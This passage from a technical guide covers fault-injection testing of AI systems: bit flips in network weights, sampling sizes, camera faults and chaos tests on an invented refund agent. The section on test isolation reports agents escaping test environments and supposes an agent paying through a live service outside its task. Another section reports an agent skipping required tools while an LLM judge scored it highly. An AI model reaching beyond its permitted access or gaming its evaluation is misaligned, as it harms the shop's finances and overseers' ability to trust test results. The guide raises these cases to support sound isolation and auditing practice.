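For 0.5, *s* and *F* are 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which no detector would register.

The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity, because it raises the exponent to 255, which the format reserves for special values. It turns 3.0 into nearly zero, because the top exponent bit of 3.0 is already 1 and the flip clears it. In a small image classifier, Bires and colleagues found that flipping one particular bit ruined accuracy for some stored values and had almost no effect for others.

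How long a soft error lasts also depends on where it strikes. An error in an activation spoils the detector's processing of one picture, and the next arrives 0.04 seconds later. A flip in a stored weight affects every picture until the computer reloads the model. The tester should therefore inject both kinds of error and report the results separately.

Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit, removes many of these faults. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore leaves out memory faults and injects only calculation errors. Huang and colleagues include memory faults because some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full protection. The detector's maker should find out what memory protection its small computer has before deciding which faults to put on the list.

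### How many faults to inject

ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Ruospo and colleagues forced each bit to 0 and then to 1, a total of 17,174,144 faults, and ran the network on 10,000 test images for each fault. This took about 37 days, so testers of larger networks need to use a sample of the possible faults.

*Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009) showed how to calculate its size, at a time when researchers picked random faults without stating how far to trust the result. As Ruospo and colleagues give the formula, the number of injections is

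n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

*N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and *p* is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Testers who don't know *p* use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. When *N* is very large, the formula reduces to t² × p × (1 − p) / e². With *p* = 0.5 and a margin of plus or minus one percentage point, the sample is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,604 injections.

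This sample estimates the overall failure rate, but it can hide a few dangerous bits. Suppose the detector's network has 20 layers of equal size, and it misses a person always and only when the top exponent bit flips in the last layer. One fault in 640 is then dangerous. A uniform sample of 9,604 faults includes about 15 of these, giving an overall failure rate of about 0.16%, which doesn't show that one kind of flip causes a failure every time.

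Measuring each of the 32 bit positions to the same margin of error takes 32 × 9,604 = 307,328 injections. At one second per injection, the campaign grows from under three hours to about three and a half days. Measuring each bit position separately in each of the 20 layers would take about 71 days.

For ResNet-20, a uniform sample of 16,625 faults, planned for a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence, put only 27 injections in the first layer, fewer than one per bit position. The average margin for a single layer was 1.57%. Sampling every bit position in every layer would have needed 4,885,760 injections. Ruospo and colleagues reduced this to 207,837 by calculating from the weights how much each bit flip would change a value, then making fewer injections where the change was small. With this method, the average margin for a single layer was 0.08%.

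Bires and colleagues also sort the stored values into ranges that react similarly to faults. For activations in their small classifier, they needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier method. Their result was within one percentage point of the result from an exhaustive campaign. However, only 60 of the 88 settings they tried stayed within that margin for every layer and bit, so an auditor should ask which settings a supplier used and how it checked them.

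Widening the margin of error is a less careful way to save time. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) tested a network on a programmable chip. Its results for each layer were similar with margins of 0.3% and 1%, but notably different in some cases with 5%. Even a margin of one percentage point is too wide for the detector's claim of 99.9%. The binomial limits used to set pass marks are a better choice for that claim.

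### Tools for injecting faults

PyTorchFI and TensorFI inject faults into networks built with the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries, respectively. Ruospo and colleagues used PyTorchFI in 2023, and Bires and colleagues still listed both tools among the available frameworks in September 2026. LLTFI works at a lower level, on the intermediate code that a compiler produces, and can trace a fault through a language model.

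Huang and colleagues found that existing tools could not target particular stages of running a language model, such as processing the prompt or generating the first token, so they built and published their own, LLMFI. It adds about 10 to 15% to the running time.

A tool may not work with the detector's version of PyTorch, even if a recent paper mentions it. The tester can check in a few minutes by setting a weight to 0.5, using the tool to flip the top exponent bit and reading the weight back. The weight should now be about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A run with the tool installed but no fault injected should also match the clean run exactly.

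### Bit flips in language models

A single wrong bit can reduce the accuracy of a language model with billions of weights. Huang and colleagues injected one bit flip per trial into three open models with about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by about four percentage points in the worst multiple-choice case and about five in the worst programming case.

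These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. One model answered only 62.79% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly when the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number was flipped, but more than 80% when the flip was in any other position. Flips did the least damage in whole-number formats, probably because a flip in an 8-bit whole number can change it by at most 128. They did the most damage in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as the 32-bit floating-point format.

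*Rotated Robustness* (2026) found rare collapses even with 8-bit whole-number weights. Its tests flipped about three in every 10,000 bits in a model with 125 million parameters. In 26 of 500 trials (5.2%), the model lost most of its ability to predict text, while most other trials stayed close to normal. Each trial flipped something like 200,000 bits at once, far more than stray radiation normally would. But when the researchers replayed the faults from some of the collapses one at a time, they found single bit flips that could cause a collapse alone.

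The damage can be hard to see. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent output, drift in meaning and abrupt failure as possible results. A customer would notice gibberish but could miss a wrong refund amount in fluent text, which is a silent failure. Testers who find a corrupted model can try to locate the damage with the method in *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025), which compares the model's internal values with those of a clean copy.

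A weak model can look robust in these tests. Huang and colleagues found that faults had little measurable effect in some languages because the models did little better than guess in them and so had hardly any accuracy to lose. An auditor should check a model's accuracy without faults before treating a small drop as evidence of robustness.

The shop in the invented refund-agent example rents its language model, so it cannot flip bits in the weights to simulate hardware faults. It can either ask the model's supplier for evidence about these faults or exclude them from its claim, and the certificate should state which it did.

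### Dirty lenses, frozen pictures and old records

Most of the detector's everyday faults will come through the camera. The survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) describes testing cars by feeding distorted inputs to their sensors. A useful test applies each distortion at several levels of strength, including some beyond the limit in the claim. These levels are invented.

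| Fault | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | Blocks 10% of the light | 20% | 40% |
| Blur from vibration | 2 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Noise in dim light, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 | Typically 5 levels | 15 levels | 40 levels |
| Frozen picture | 0.08 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Missing fields in an order record | One | Three | All |
| Stale order record | 1 minute old | 1 hour old | 1 day old |

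Suppose the detector misses 0.05% of people at 10% dust, 0.08% at 20% and 30% at 40%. It passes at the claimed limit of 20%, but a test at that level alone would not reveal that the miss rate rises sharply somewhere between 20% and 40%. The tester should add runs at 25% and 30%, because a factory that cleans the lens an hour late may already be past the limit.

Frozen pictures need a different response from dust, because training can't help a network find a person who isn't in the picture. The software has to detect that the picture has stopped changing. Pictures from a working camera nearly always differ slightly, even when they show an empty floor, so identical pictures in a row suggest a fault. Waiting for three identical pictures uses 0.12 of the software's 0.2 seconds. The tester should also try a frozen picture with a little artificial noise added, to find out whether a faulty camera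 could get past the check.

### Changed words and missing records

Two examples from AESIA's guide show how to test faults in data, and each leaves a gap that an auditor could close. In the false-report test, changing 5% of the words at random means six words in a report of 120. If the report contains three of the keywords that might tip the classification, the chance that the six changes miss all three is

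(114 × 113 × 112) / (120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 0.86

About 86% of the altered reports therefore keep their original keywords, and random replacements will seldom add new ones. The test measures sensitivity to general changes in wording but provides little evidence about the risk that prompted it.

A better test could build on a separate check in the guide. In that check, the provider extracts words associated with true and false reports, uses their frequencies to build a simple function, and compares its answers with the software's. A tester could use the same word list to deliberately swap or insert words in the reports. The results should count true reports that the software now calls false separately from the opposite error, which is less serious.

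The staff-promotion software flags employees whose records contain less information than average and estimates the missing values. A tester can check this by deleting some fields from complete records and comparing the new ranking with the original. For example, if 100 employees have 20 fields each and the tester deletes five fields for ten of them, the average falls to 19.5 and the software flags those ten, who now have 15 fields each.

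Suppose one of the connected databases fails and every record loses the same five fields. The average falls to 15, no record is below it, and no alert appears. The provider can fix this by also comparing each record with a fixed minimum. Stale records would trigger no alert either, because an old appraisal fills its field just as a new one does, so the test also needs records with wrong dates.

The tester should check the estimates separately because they are based on employees with complete records, who may differ from the others. If information is missing mostly for people who have just joined or returned from long leave, the tester should delete fields in that pattern rather than at random.

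### What random injection misses

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) showed the limits of random testing in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They made 5,000 random fault injections in simulation over several weeks, using driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu, and found no safety hazard. In 1.93% of the single-bit injections, a silent error reached the steering, throttle or brakes, but the car recovered each time. Another 7.35% of injections made the computer crash or hang.

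They give several reasons why random faults had so little effect. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a wrong value soon disappears. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands. In most traffic scenes, a brief burst of acceleration doesn't cause a collision.

Their tool, DriveFI, looks for the moments when a fault would matter. It calculates a safety margin

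δ = d_safe − d_stop

where *d_safe* is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d_stop* is the distance it needs to stop. A statistical model of the driving system predicts the margin after each possible fault. DriveFI then selects the faults that would turn a positive margin into zero or less. In one example, another car cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment causes a crash.

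DriveFI selected 561 faults from a list of 98,400 in under four hours. Testing the whole list in simulation would have taken 615 days. When the researchers injected the selected faults, 460 caused hazards, and these clustered in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

DriveFI found dangerous cases much faster than random testing, but these figures probably overstate the difference, because DriveFI searched among harsher faults. Its list consisted of software outputs forced to extreme values, whereas the random campaign included single-bit flips in the graphics processor. If the 5,000 random runs had drawn evenly from the same list, about 23 of them should have hit one of the 460 hazards (5,000 × 460 / 98,400). None did, so the random runs must have used largely other, milder faults.

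Later work applies the same idea inside the network. Bires and colleagues cite methods that rank bits or weights by how sensitive the output is to them, then concentrate on the most sensitive ones. They point out that these methods find weak spots but do not estimate a failure rate. A supplier who reports "460 hazards in 561 injections" has not shown that 82% of all faults are dangerous, because the tool selects for dangerous faults.

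Whoever tests the detector should therefore use a random sample to estimate the rate and a search to find the worst cases. For a simple search, the tester can pick the recordings in which the detector recognised somebody latest, and freeze or darken the picture just before that moment.

### What the car standards ask for

The car industry has the most developed rules on fault injection for this kind of product. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lists fault injection as a test method and recommends it more strongly as the possible harm increases. At the highest risk level, no more than 1% of the failure rate of safety-related hardware may come from faults that could violate a safety goal on their own. *Whose Fault Is It?* describes how engineers estimate the rates the standard requires by picking random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle, analysing a fault at each, and calculating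 the rates with a margin of error.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network can miss a pedestrian in fog without any malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), the specification for AI in road vehicles, also covers inadequate outputs such as this, along with systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and has a section on fault models.

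A supplier that follows ISO/PAS 8800 may not have injected faults into its network. Ansys, a maker of simulation software, describes robustness testing as one of several validation methods the document suggests. An auditor who sees the standard named in a supplier's file should ask which methods the supplier chose and why.

The detector's maker could borrow from these documents, although neither covers a factory press. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to a machine-learning function that detects objects for a vehicle, which is technically close to detecting people in front of a machine.

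### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The most realistic hardware test is to put the device in a beam of radiation. Bires and colleagues note that this requires a special facility and the finished device, and is expensive to repeat. Simulating the circuits captures more detail than software injection but needs a model of the chip and runs slowly. Software injection is cheap and works before the hardware exists, but it is less accurate. Bires and colleagues chose single-bit flips as a well-defined set of faults for comparing sampling methods, and do not claim that real faults resemble them.

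Injecting faults in software can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, and the two errors may not cancel out. Jha and colleagues flipped bits in values that the processor was about to use. This makes the measured failure rate too high, because it leaves out the many real faults that the circuits would have overwritten or ignored. Flipping only one bit at a time can make the rate too low, because one particle can disturb several bits. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight instead of one, one model's average accuracy over the 13 tasks fell from 63.97% to 61.92%.

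Some physical faults also push bits in only one direction. Hettinga reports in *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* that the French research institute CEA-Leti used lasers to inject faults into models on microcontrollers and studied faults that set bits to 1 rather than flipping them. Most weights lie between −2 and 2, and every number in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Setting that bit to 1 can make the weight enormous, which a fault that only clears bits cannot do. Tests that flip bits at random mix the two kinds of change.

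Realism is easier to check for lens faults. The maker can film the same approaches with a clean camera and a dusty one side by side, then add artificial haze to the clean recordings. If the detector misses 15 of 500 people through real dust but only two through the haze, the haze is too mild, perhaps because real dust forms uneven blotches that hide part of a body. The maker could adjust the haze until the results match and then confirm the match on new recordings, or use haze only for exploratory tests and real dust for the test the detector must pass. The factory's own dirty lens covers would be the best test material, if staff keep them when fitting new ones.

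## Fault tests on language-model agents and the services they call

Testers can interfere with everything that passes between the invented refund agent and the services around it, where most of the faults on its list occur, though they can't corrupt the weights of its rented language model. Software companies run such tests using a method called chaos engineering. They inject faults into a running distributed system as an experiment, state what they expect to happen, and limit the damage. Gupta, who applies the method to agents in ReliabilityBench, traces it to tools that Netflix built to break its own services on purpose.

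### The steps of an experiment

Suppose the tester wants to know what the agent does when the payment service completes a refund but its reply never arrives. The figures in this example are invented.

1. Define normal behaviour. Without a fault, the agent pays 98 of 100 valid requests exactly once within a minute and passes the other two to staff.
2. State the expectation. When the reply is missing, the agent checks the payment's status before trying again. No order receives two payments, and the customer hears about the delay within two minutes.
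3. Limit the damage. The tester uses a test copy of the payment service with invented customers and stops the experiment if total payments exceed €5,000.
4. Inject the fault. The injector lets the refund request through and discards the reply.
5. Observe. The tester records every payment, message and tool call for an hour, because an agent that retries after ten minutes would look safe in a shorter test.
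6. Restore. The tester removes the fault, checks that the agent finishes the waiting cases correctly, and resets the database.

Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*. It recommends running fault experiments at least monthly. For each scenario, it recommends written acceptance criteria that cover the expected fallback, the acceptable loss of performance and the recovery time.

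### Where the injector sits

The fault injector is usually a small program between the agent and a service, so the agent's code can stay the same. ReliabilityBench wraps each tool call in such a program. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses an injector that intercepts tool calls made over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It appears to the agent as the real service and to the service as the agent.

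AgentChaos, another testing tool, intercepts the web traffic between an agent and its language model, according to its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also covers faults in safety checks, such as a pass recorded for a request that breaks the rules. The refund agent's rule check would need a test for this kind of fault.

The timing of a fault matters as much as its location. When ReliabilityBench simulates a timeout, it returns an error message without running the tool. The MCP tool can also drop a call before it reaches the service. No money has moved in either case, so the agent can safely try again. To test whether the agent pays twice, the injector has to forward the request, let the service make the payment, and then withhold the reply. An auditor who reads "timeout test passed" should ask whether the fault came before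 or after the payment.

The table shows how a tester might inject six faults. The last one assumes that the shop has split the work between one agent that checks orders and another that pays.

| Fault | What the injector does | What the tester checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Forwards the refund request, then withholds the reply for 30 seconds | One payment for the order |
| Rate limit | Answers "too many requests" to every call for a minute | One payment after the minute ends; few calls during it |
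| Truncated reply | Cuts the list of past payments after the first entry | No refund for an order whose earlier refund was further down the list |
| Changed data format | Gives the amount in cents, as 4500 instead of 45.00 | The customer receives €45, or staff receive the case |
| Stale data | Returns the order as it was before staff refunded it | No payment |
| Lost message between agents | Discards the result of the order check | No payment without a completed check; staff receive the case |

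Agents seem to cope much better with tool errors, such as timeouts and rate limits, than with data-quality faults, such as truncated, reformatted or stale replies. A timeout or rate limit produces an obvious error, while a faulty reply can look normal. *AgentCheck* (2026) ran five agent configurations through ten tests for each of 12 fault types. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests for each kind of tool error and 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of data-quality fault.

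Training can help with some of these faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) trained two small models to reject or repair faulty replies. All five trained versions avoided errors on the fault used in training, but when the service gave the same wrong answer to every query, all five were wrong every time. A refund agent that queries a stale order database twice has the same problem, because the second reply will agree with the first. The stale-data test therefore needs an independent record, such as the payment history, that a well-designed agent could consult.

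### Judging a run by its final state

An agent that writes "Your refund of €45 is on its way" may have issued the refund once, twice or not at all, so the tester should judge the run by the records it leaves. In ReliabilityBench, a short program compares the system's state before and after each task. For a flight booking, the program checks that the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name.

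The equivalent check for a refund would require exactly one completed payment for the order, of the right amount and to the right customer, with no change to any other order. If there is no payment but staff have received the case, the result is safe but incomplete, and the tester should count it separately. The check should read the payment service's ledger directly, because the fault may also corrupt a check that goes through the injector.

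Many studies use another language model as the judge, which is convenient when a task has no single correct final state, but the judge may reward an answer for being plausible. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent converted units from memory and ignored the tools it was supposed to use. The judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The same pattern appeared in 27 of 450 runs with faults, and nearly as often in runs without them. Converting units from memory is mostly harmless, but a refund agent that calls an order eligible without looking it up could pay the wrong person.

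### What ReliabilityBench measured

Gupta gave two agents 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One agent used ReAct, a design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The other used Reflexion, which also makes the agent review its failures before trying again. Each agent ran every task twice at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without faults, for 480 runs per language model. Gupta tested two models and did another 320 runs on separate fault types, for a total of 1,280 runs. In the fault condition, about one tool call in six went wrong.

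Agents using the main model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the strongest level of rewording, which also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The design gives 160 runs at each level, half of them with faults, so successes fell from 155 to 141.

Fourteen extra failures in 160 runs would be good evidence if the runs were independent, but each task accounts for eight runs. Two tasks that always fail after rewording would therefore produce 16 failures. Gupta reports results by domain, not task, so readers can't tell how widely the failures were spread. The comparison model, GPT-4o, also fell, from 95.0% to 88.75%, but it was tested on the same 20 tasks.

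The ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and the Reflexion agent from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that the simpler design recovers better and suggests that self-review may worsen the effects of faults. A standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.13, so two equally good designs would differ by this much or more about 13% of the time. The test also assumes that the faults are independent, but several may have occurred in the same run or task, which would weaken the evidence further.

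The comparison of fault types is even weaker. Each type had 80 runs. Of these, 79 succeeded with timeouts only, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits. Gupta calls rate limits the most harmful and speculates that a mixture may help agents adapt, but the mixture had only two more successful runs than rate limits alone.

These percentages come from only two runs per setting on two models that are several generations old, so they don't predict how a current agent will behave. The design is still a good template because it combines written fault profiles with automatic final-state checks. The experiment cost under $10, so testers could afford to run many more tasks, although a newer model may cost more per run.

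### Faults that a retry cannot fix

Iannillo and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tested two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. They ran each combination three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them.

The two results aren't directly comparable because the later study's models, tasks and scoring all differ from Gupta's. Fault persistence probably explains part of the gap. An agent can get past many of Gupta's faults, including timeouts and ordinary rate limits, by retrying. In the later study, 91.3% of the fault profile was permanent. Once a permanent fault starts, it affects every later call that matches it, so retrying the same call doesn't help.

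The researchers took this mix from 57,240 discussions in 1,774 public software projects. They note that people tend to report persistent, reproducible problems, and they describe their profile as a stress test, not a certification instrument. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were brief or intermittent, so the study provides almost no evidence about such faults.

The refund agent should be tested with a brief and a lasting version of each fault on the list, because the right response depends on how long the fault lasts. If the payment service is down for ten seconds, the agent should wait and pay once, but if it is down all afternoon, the agent should stop trying and tell somebody.

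The larger model was no better at withstanding faults. It completed 91.1% of the faulted runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one, though the uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero. Both models come from one family, so the result may not hold for other families. Still, a supplier who switches to a larger model should repeat the fault tests rather than assume an improvement.

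### Lost and damaged messages between agents

When several agents share a job, the messages between them can go wrong too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including website administration, online shopping and software repair. They used three models and three ways of arranging the agents:

- In the sequential layout, information passes along a single chain from a planner to a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker.
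- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the work to a worker and checks the result.
- The flat layout keeps the chain but adds a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker.

The main experiment scheduled 16,200 runs with a fault, such as a lost, late, outdated, incomplete or altered message. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those ended in failure. This figure includes tasks that the agents might have failed without the fault. It also reflects a strict definition of success, since some tasks required the right supporting evidence as well as the right answer.

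Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the final handover of evidence was lost. In one run, the verifier accepted an otherwise valid message that was missing three required fields. A shop could have the same problem if the checking agent's message arrived with "eligible, €45" but without the line "€20 already refunded".

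The flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of the faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The faults at the final handover damaged one route, but the flat layout's direct route still carried an undamaged copy of the same evidence. A spare route helps only if the same fault doesn't reach it. When a fault occurred before the two routes separated, the flat layout's advantage was below 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller follow-up, the flat layout succeeded in all 18 runs when only the first handover was faulty and in none when every route was faulty.

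In another follow-up test, the flat layout completed every faulted task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence along the way. The final state was still correct because of the direct route. An auditor should therefore read the logs of successful runs as well, because the next fault may affect that route.

An agent can also recover from a lost message by looking up the data again. In the administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a message was lost while the agent was still consulting a website. In 82 runs the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The timing of a lost message can therefore matter more than its type, so the tester should try the same fault at several points in a refund.

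*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* appears to reach the opposite conclusion about layouts. A hierarchical layout lost 5.5% of its performance, while two others lost 10.5% and 23.7%. This study put mistakes into the agents' answers instead of disturbing delivery, and a layout in which agents discuss the work gives them a chance to notice a mistake. Neither result shows that one layout is the most robust in general.

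*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects a broader set of 15 faults by changing instructions, rewriting agents' outputs and rerouting messages. One example is an instruction to take 10% off orders over $100 while keeping the discount to $5 at most, which is impossible. Designs that loop back to check their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. More capable models were sometimes more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed instructions more strictly. For some faults, a second language model writes the corrupted text, so the tester should read a sample to check that it contains the intended fault.

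### Comparing runs with and without the fault

An agent may fail during a fault test for reasons unrelated to the fault, so testers usually run the same task twice from the same starting data, once with the fault and once without. A good control also keeps the fault injector in place but idle during the fault-free run, as Iannillo and colleagues did, to make sure that the injector itself doesn't disturb the agent.

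Matching works less well when the agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, with or without a harmless fault. In 300 independent pairs, the tester should expect the clean run to succeed and the faulted run to fail 27 times (300 × 0.9 × 0.1). The reverse should also happen 27 times. A tester who looks only for tasks that passed without the fault and failed with it would blame the fault for 27 failures it didn't cause.

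Zhou and colleagues use a measure with this weakness. It is the share of successful clean runs whose faulted partner failed:

L = (pairs where the clean run succeeds and the faulted run fails) / (pairs where the clean run succeeds)

For the harmless fault, L would be 27/270, or 10%. The reported values range from 36.8% to 97.2%, which is probably too high for random variation to explain. A supplier who reports an L of 8% may have measured only the agent's ordinary inconsistency.

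McNemar's test avoids the problem by comparing the two kinds of disagreement, which are equally likely if the fault has no effect. Suppose 45 of the 300 pairs fail only with the fault and 15 fail only without it. The success rate is ten percentage points lower with the fault, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. With 50 pairs and a split of eight to three, the drop is also ten points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Here too, repeats of one conversation provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

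Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness as a ratio:

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

The ratio helps compare agents of different ability, but it can mislead a buyer. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 57% scores 0.95, while one that falls from 99% to 90% scores 0.91, even though the shop would prefer the second agent. The auditor should report both accuracies next to the ratio. Rabanser and colleagues also keep harmful actions out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. For the same reason, the auditor should count double payments separately.

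Slowdowns are especially hard to attribute to a particular fault. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built llmmas-otel, which records each model call, tool call and message in the same format with and without faults. They delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system of several agents that write software together. Over 30 tasks with five runs each, the total running time grew by a mean of 48.1 times the delay and a median of 13.9 times.

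Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay spreading through the system. That is possible, but a one-second wait doesn't change the text that the next agent reads, so it is hard to see how it could add another 47 seconds. ChatDev's conversations vary in length from run to run, and a few long ones could raise the average well above the median. The paper reports no comparison between two sets of clean runs, which would have shown how much of the difference was ordinary variation. In a simple two-agent demonstration, the slowdown was close to the injected second.

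The agent's choices also determine which faults it encounters. In the MCP study, 55 of the 450 runs that should have contained faults had none, 17 of them because the agent answered without evidence and never called a tool. Excluding all 55 increases the drop in the score from 60% to 67%. One framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run and another 1.8, partly because they called tools at different rates. Fixing the random seed doesn't ensure that agents encounter the same faults, because the injector's choices also depend on the calls the agent has made.

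The refund tester can avoid much of the trouble by tying the fault to an event, such as "the reply to the first payment request for this order", instead of giving every call a 20% chance of failure. The tester can then check the log to see whether the event occurred. If the agent never sent a payment request, the run provides no evidence about lost replies and shouldn't count as a pass.

### Choosing a fault-injection tool

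The studies cover different parts of an agent system, and a supplier who uses one tool will leave gaps.

| Study or tool | Where it injects faults | Main faults | Gaps for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Tool calls | Timeouts, rate limits, partial and stale replies, changed formats | Messages between agents; payments completed before a timeout |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool calls over MCP | Errors, delays, calls that never return, wrong values | Truncated or partial replies; changed formats |
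| AgentChaos | Connection to the language model | 65 settings, including truncated and empty replies | Faults inside the payment service |
| Jia and colleagues | Instructions, agents' outputs, message routes | Conflicting instructions, invented facts, repeated messages | Slow or unavailable services |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | Lost, late, stale, partial and altered messages | Faults in the model or the tools themselves |
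| Seyedghorban and colleagues | Messages, tool calls, model calls | Delays, losses, rate limits, malformed replies | The paper tests only delays |

AgentChaos can test an agent without changes to the agent's code. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists the AgentChaos paper in its references as accepted by a software engineering conference. The tool's developers tested five agent systems with four models and report that success rates fell by up to 50 percentage points. According to the AgentChaos package page, truncated and empty replies did more harm than more severe faults because they spread silently, and automated diagnosis of truncation was right only 4.3% of the time. A tester with little time should probably start with truncated replies that look complete.

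### Keeping the test away from live systems

In 2026, agents under test reached live systems outside their test environments. Before the first fault is injected, an auditor should therefore verify, with evidence, that the test environment is isolated.

Fault tests make escapes more likely because they cause an agent to depart from its usual steps. In one of the frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested, the agent typically responded to a failed tool by planning with a different one. If the refund agent's test payment service stops responding and the agent also has access to the live one, it may use that instead, and real money would leave the shop's account. The test ledger would show no payment, so the tester might record the result as safe.

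An agent told to "use only the test service" may still be able to reach live services. The tester should therefore remove live passwords and access keys from the test installation, block all outgoing connections except those the test needs, and replace customers' addresses so that no real person receives a message. Someone should then try to reach the live payment service from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The connection to the rented language model usually has to stay open, so it needs its own restrictions and logs.

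The auditor can check the shop's live payment records for the hours of the test and look for blocked connection attempts in the network log. A blocked attempt shows that the barrier worked, but it is also a finding about the agent, which tried to act outside the limits of its task. The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them, and the tester needs a way to stop every run at once without the agent's cooperation.

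## Mathematical proofs of robustness and what they add to an audit

Tests of the hypothetical person detector cover only the pictures used in them. For some neural networks, a program can prove that no small change to a given picture will alter the network's answer. Researchers call such networks "certified" or "certifiably robust", even if no certifier has assessed them.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its answer stays the same throughout some region around that input. That guarantee is about a mathematical function, whereas a certifier's statement is about whether a product, process or organisation meets a set of written requirements. Both senses of certification appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks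 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of an annual contest between proof programs. One set of problems comes from an aerospace company that needs approval from certification authorities, and another lists each network's "certified accuracy".

If the detector's maker advertises "certified robustness to image disturbances", this may mean only that an engineer at the maker ran free software on stored pictures and proved that the answers hold when each pixel value changes by at most two levels out of 255. The factory owner could mistake the claim for a test by an outside body with a dusty lens, so the owner should ask who issued the certificate and what change it covers. A certificate from a certifier also doesn't imply that there is a mathematical proof.

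### How a program proves a property

Formal verification starts with a precisely stated property, such as "If no pixel value in this picture changes by more than ε, the network still answers 'person'." A verification program then calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce within that limit. If even the lowest possible score still means "person", the program has proved the property. If it finds a picture within the limit that gets a different answer, that counterexample refutes the property. Otherwise the result is unknown.

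A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. It receives two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a positive score means "person":

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

For a picture with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3. With ε = 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ lies between 0.35 and 0.45. So h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.1, which proves the property.

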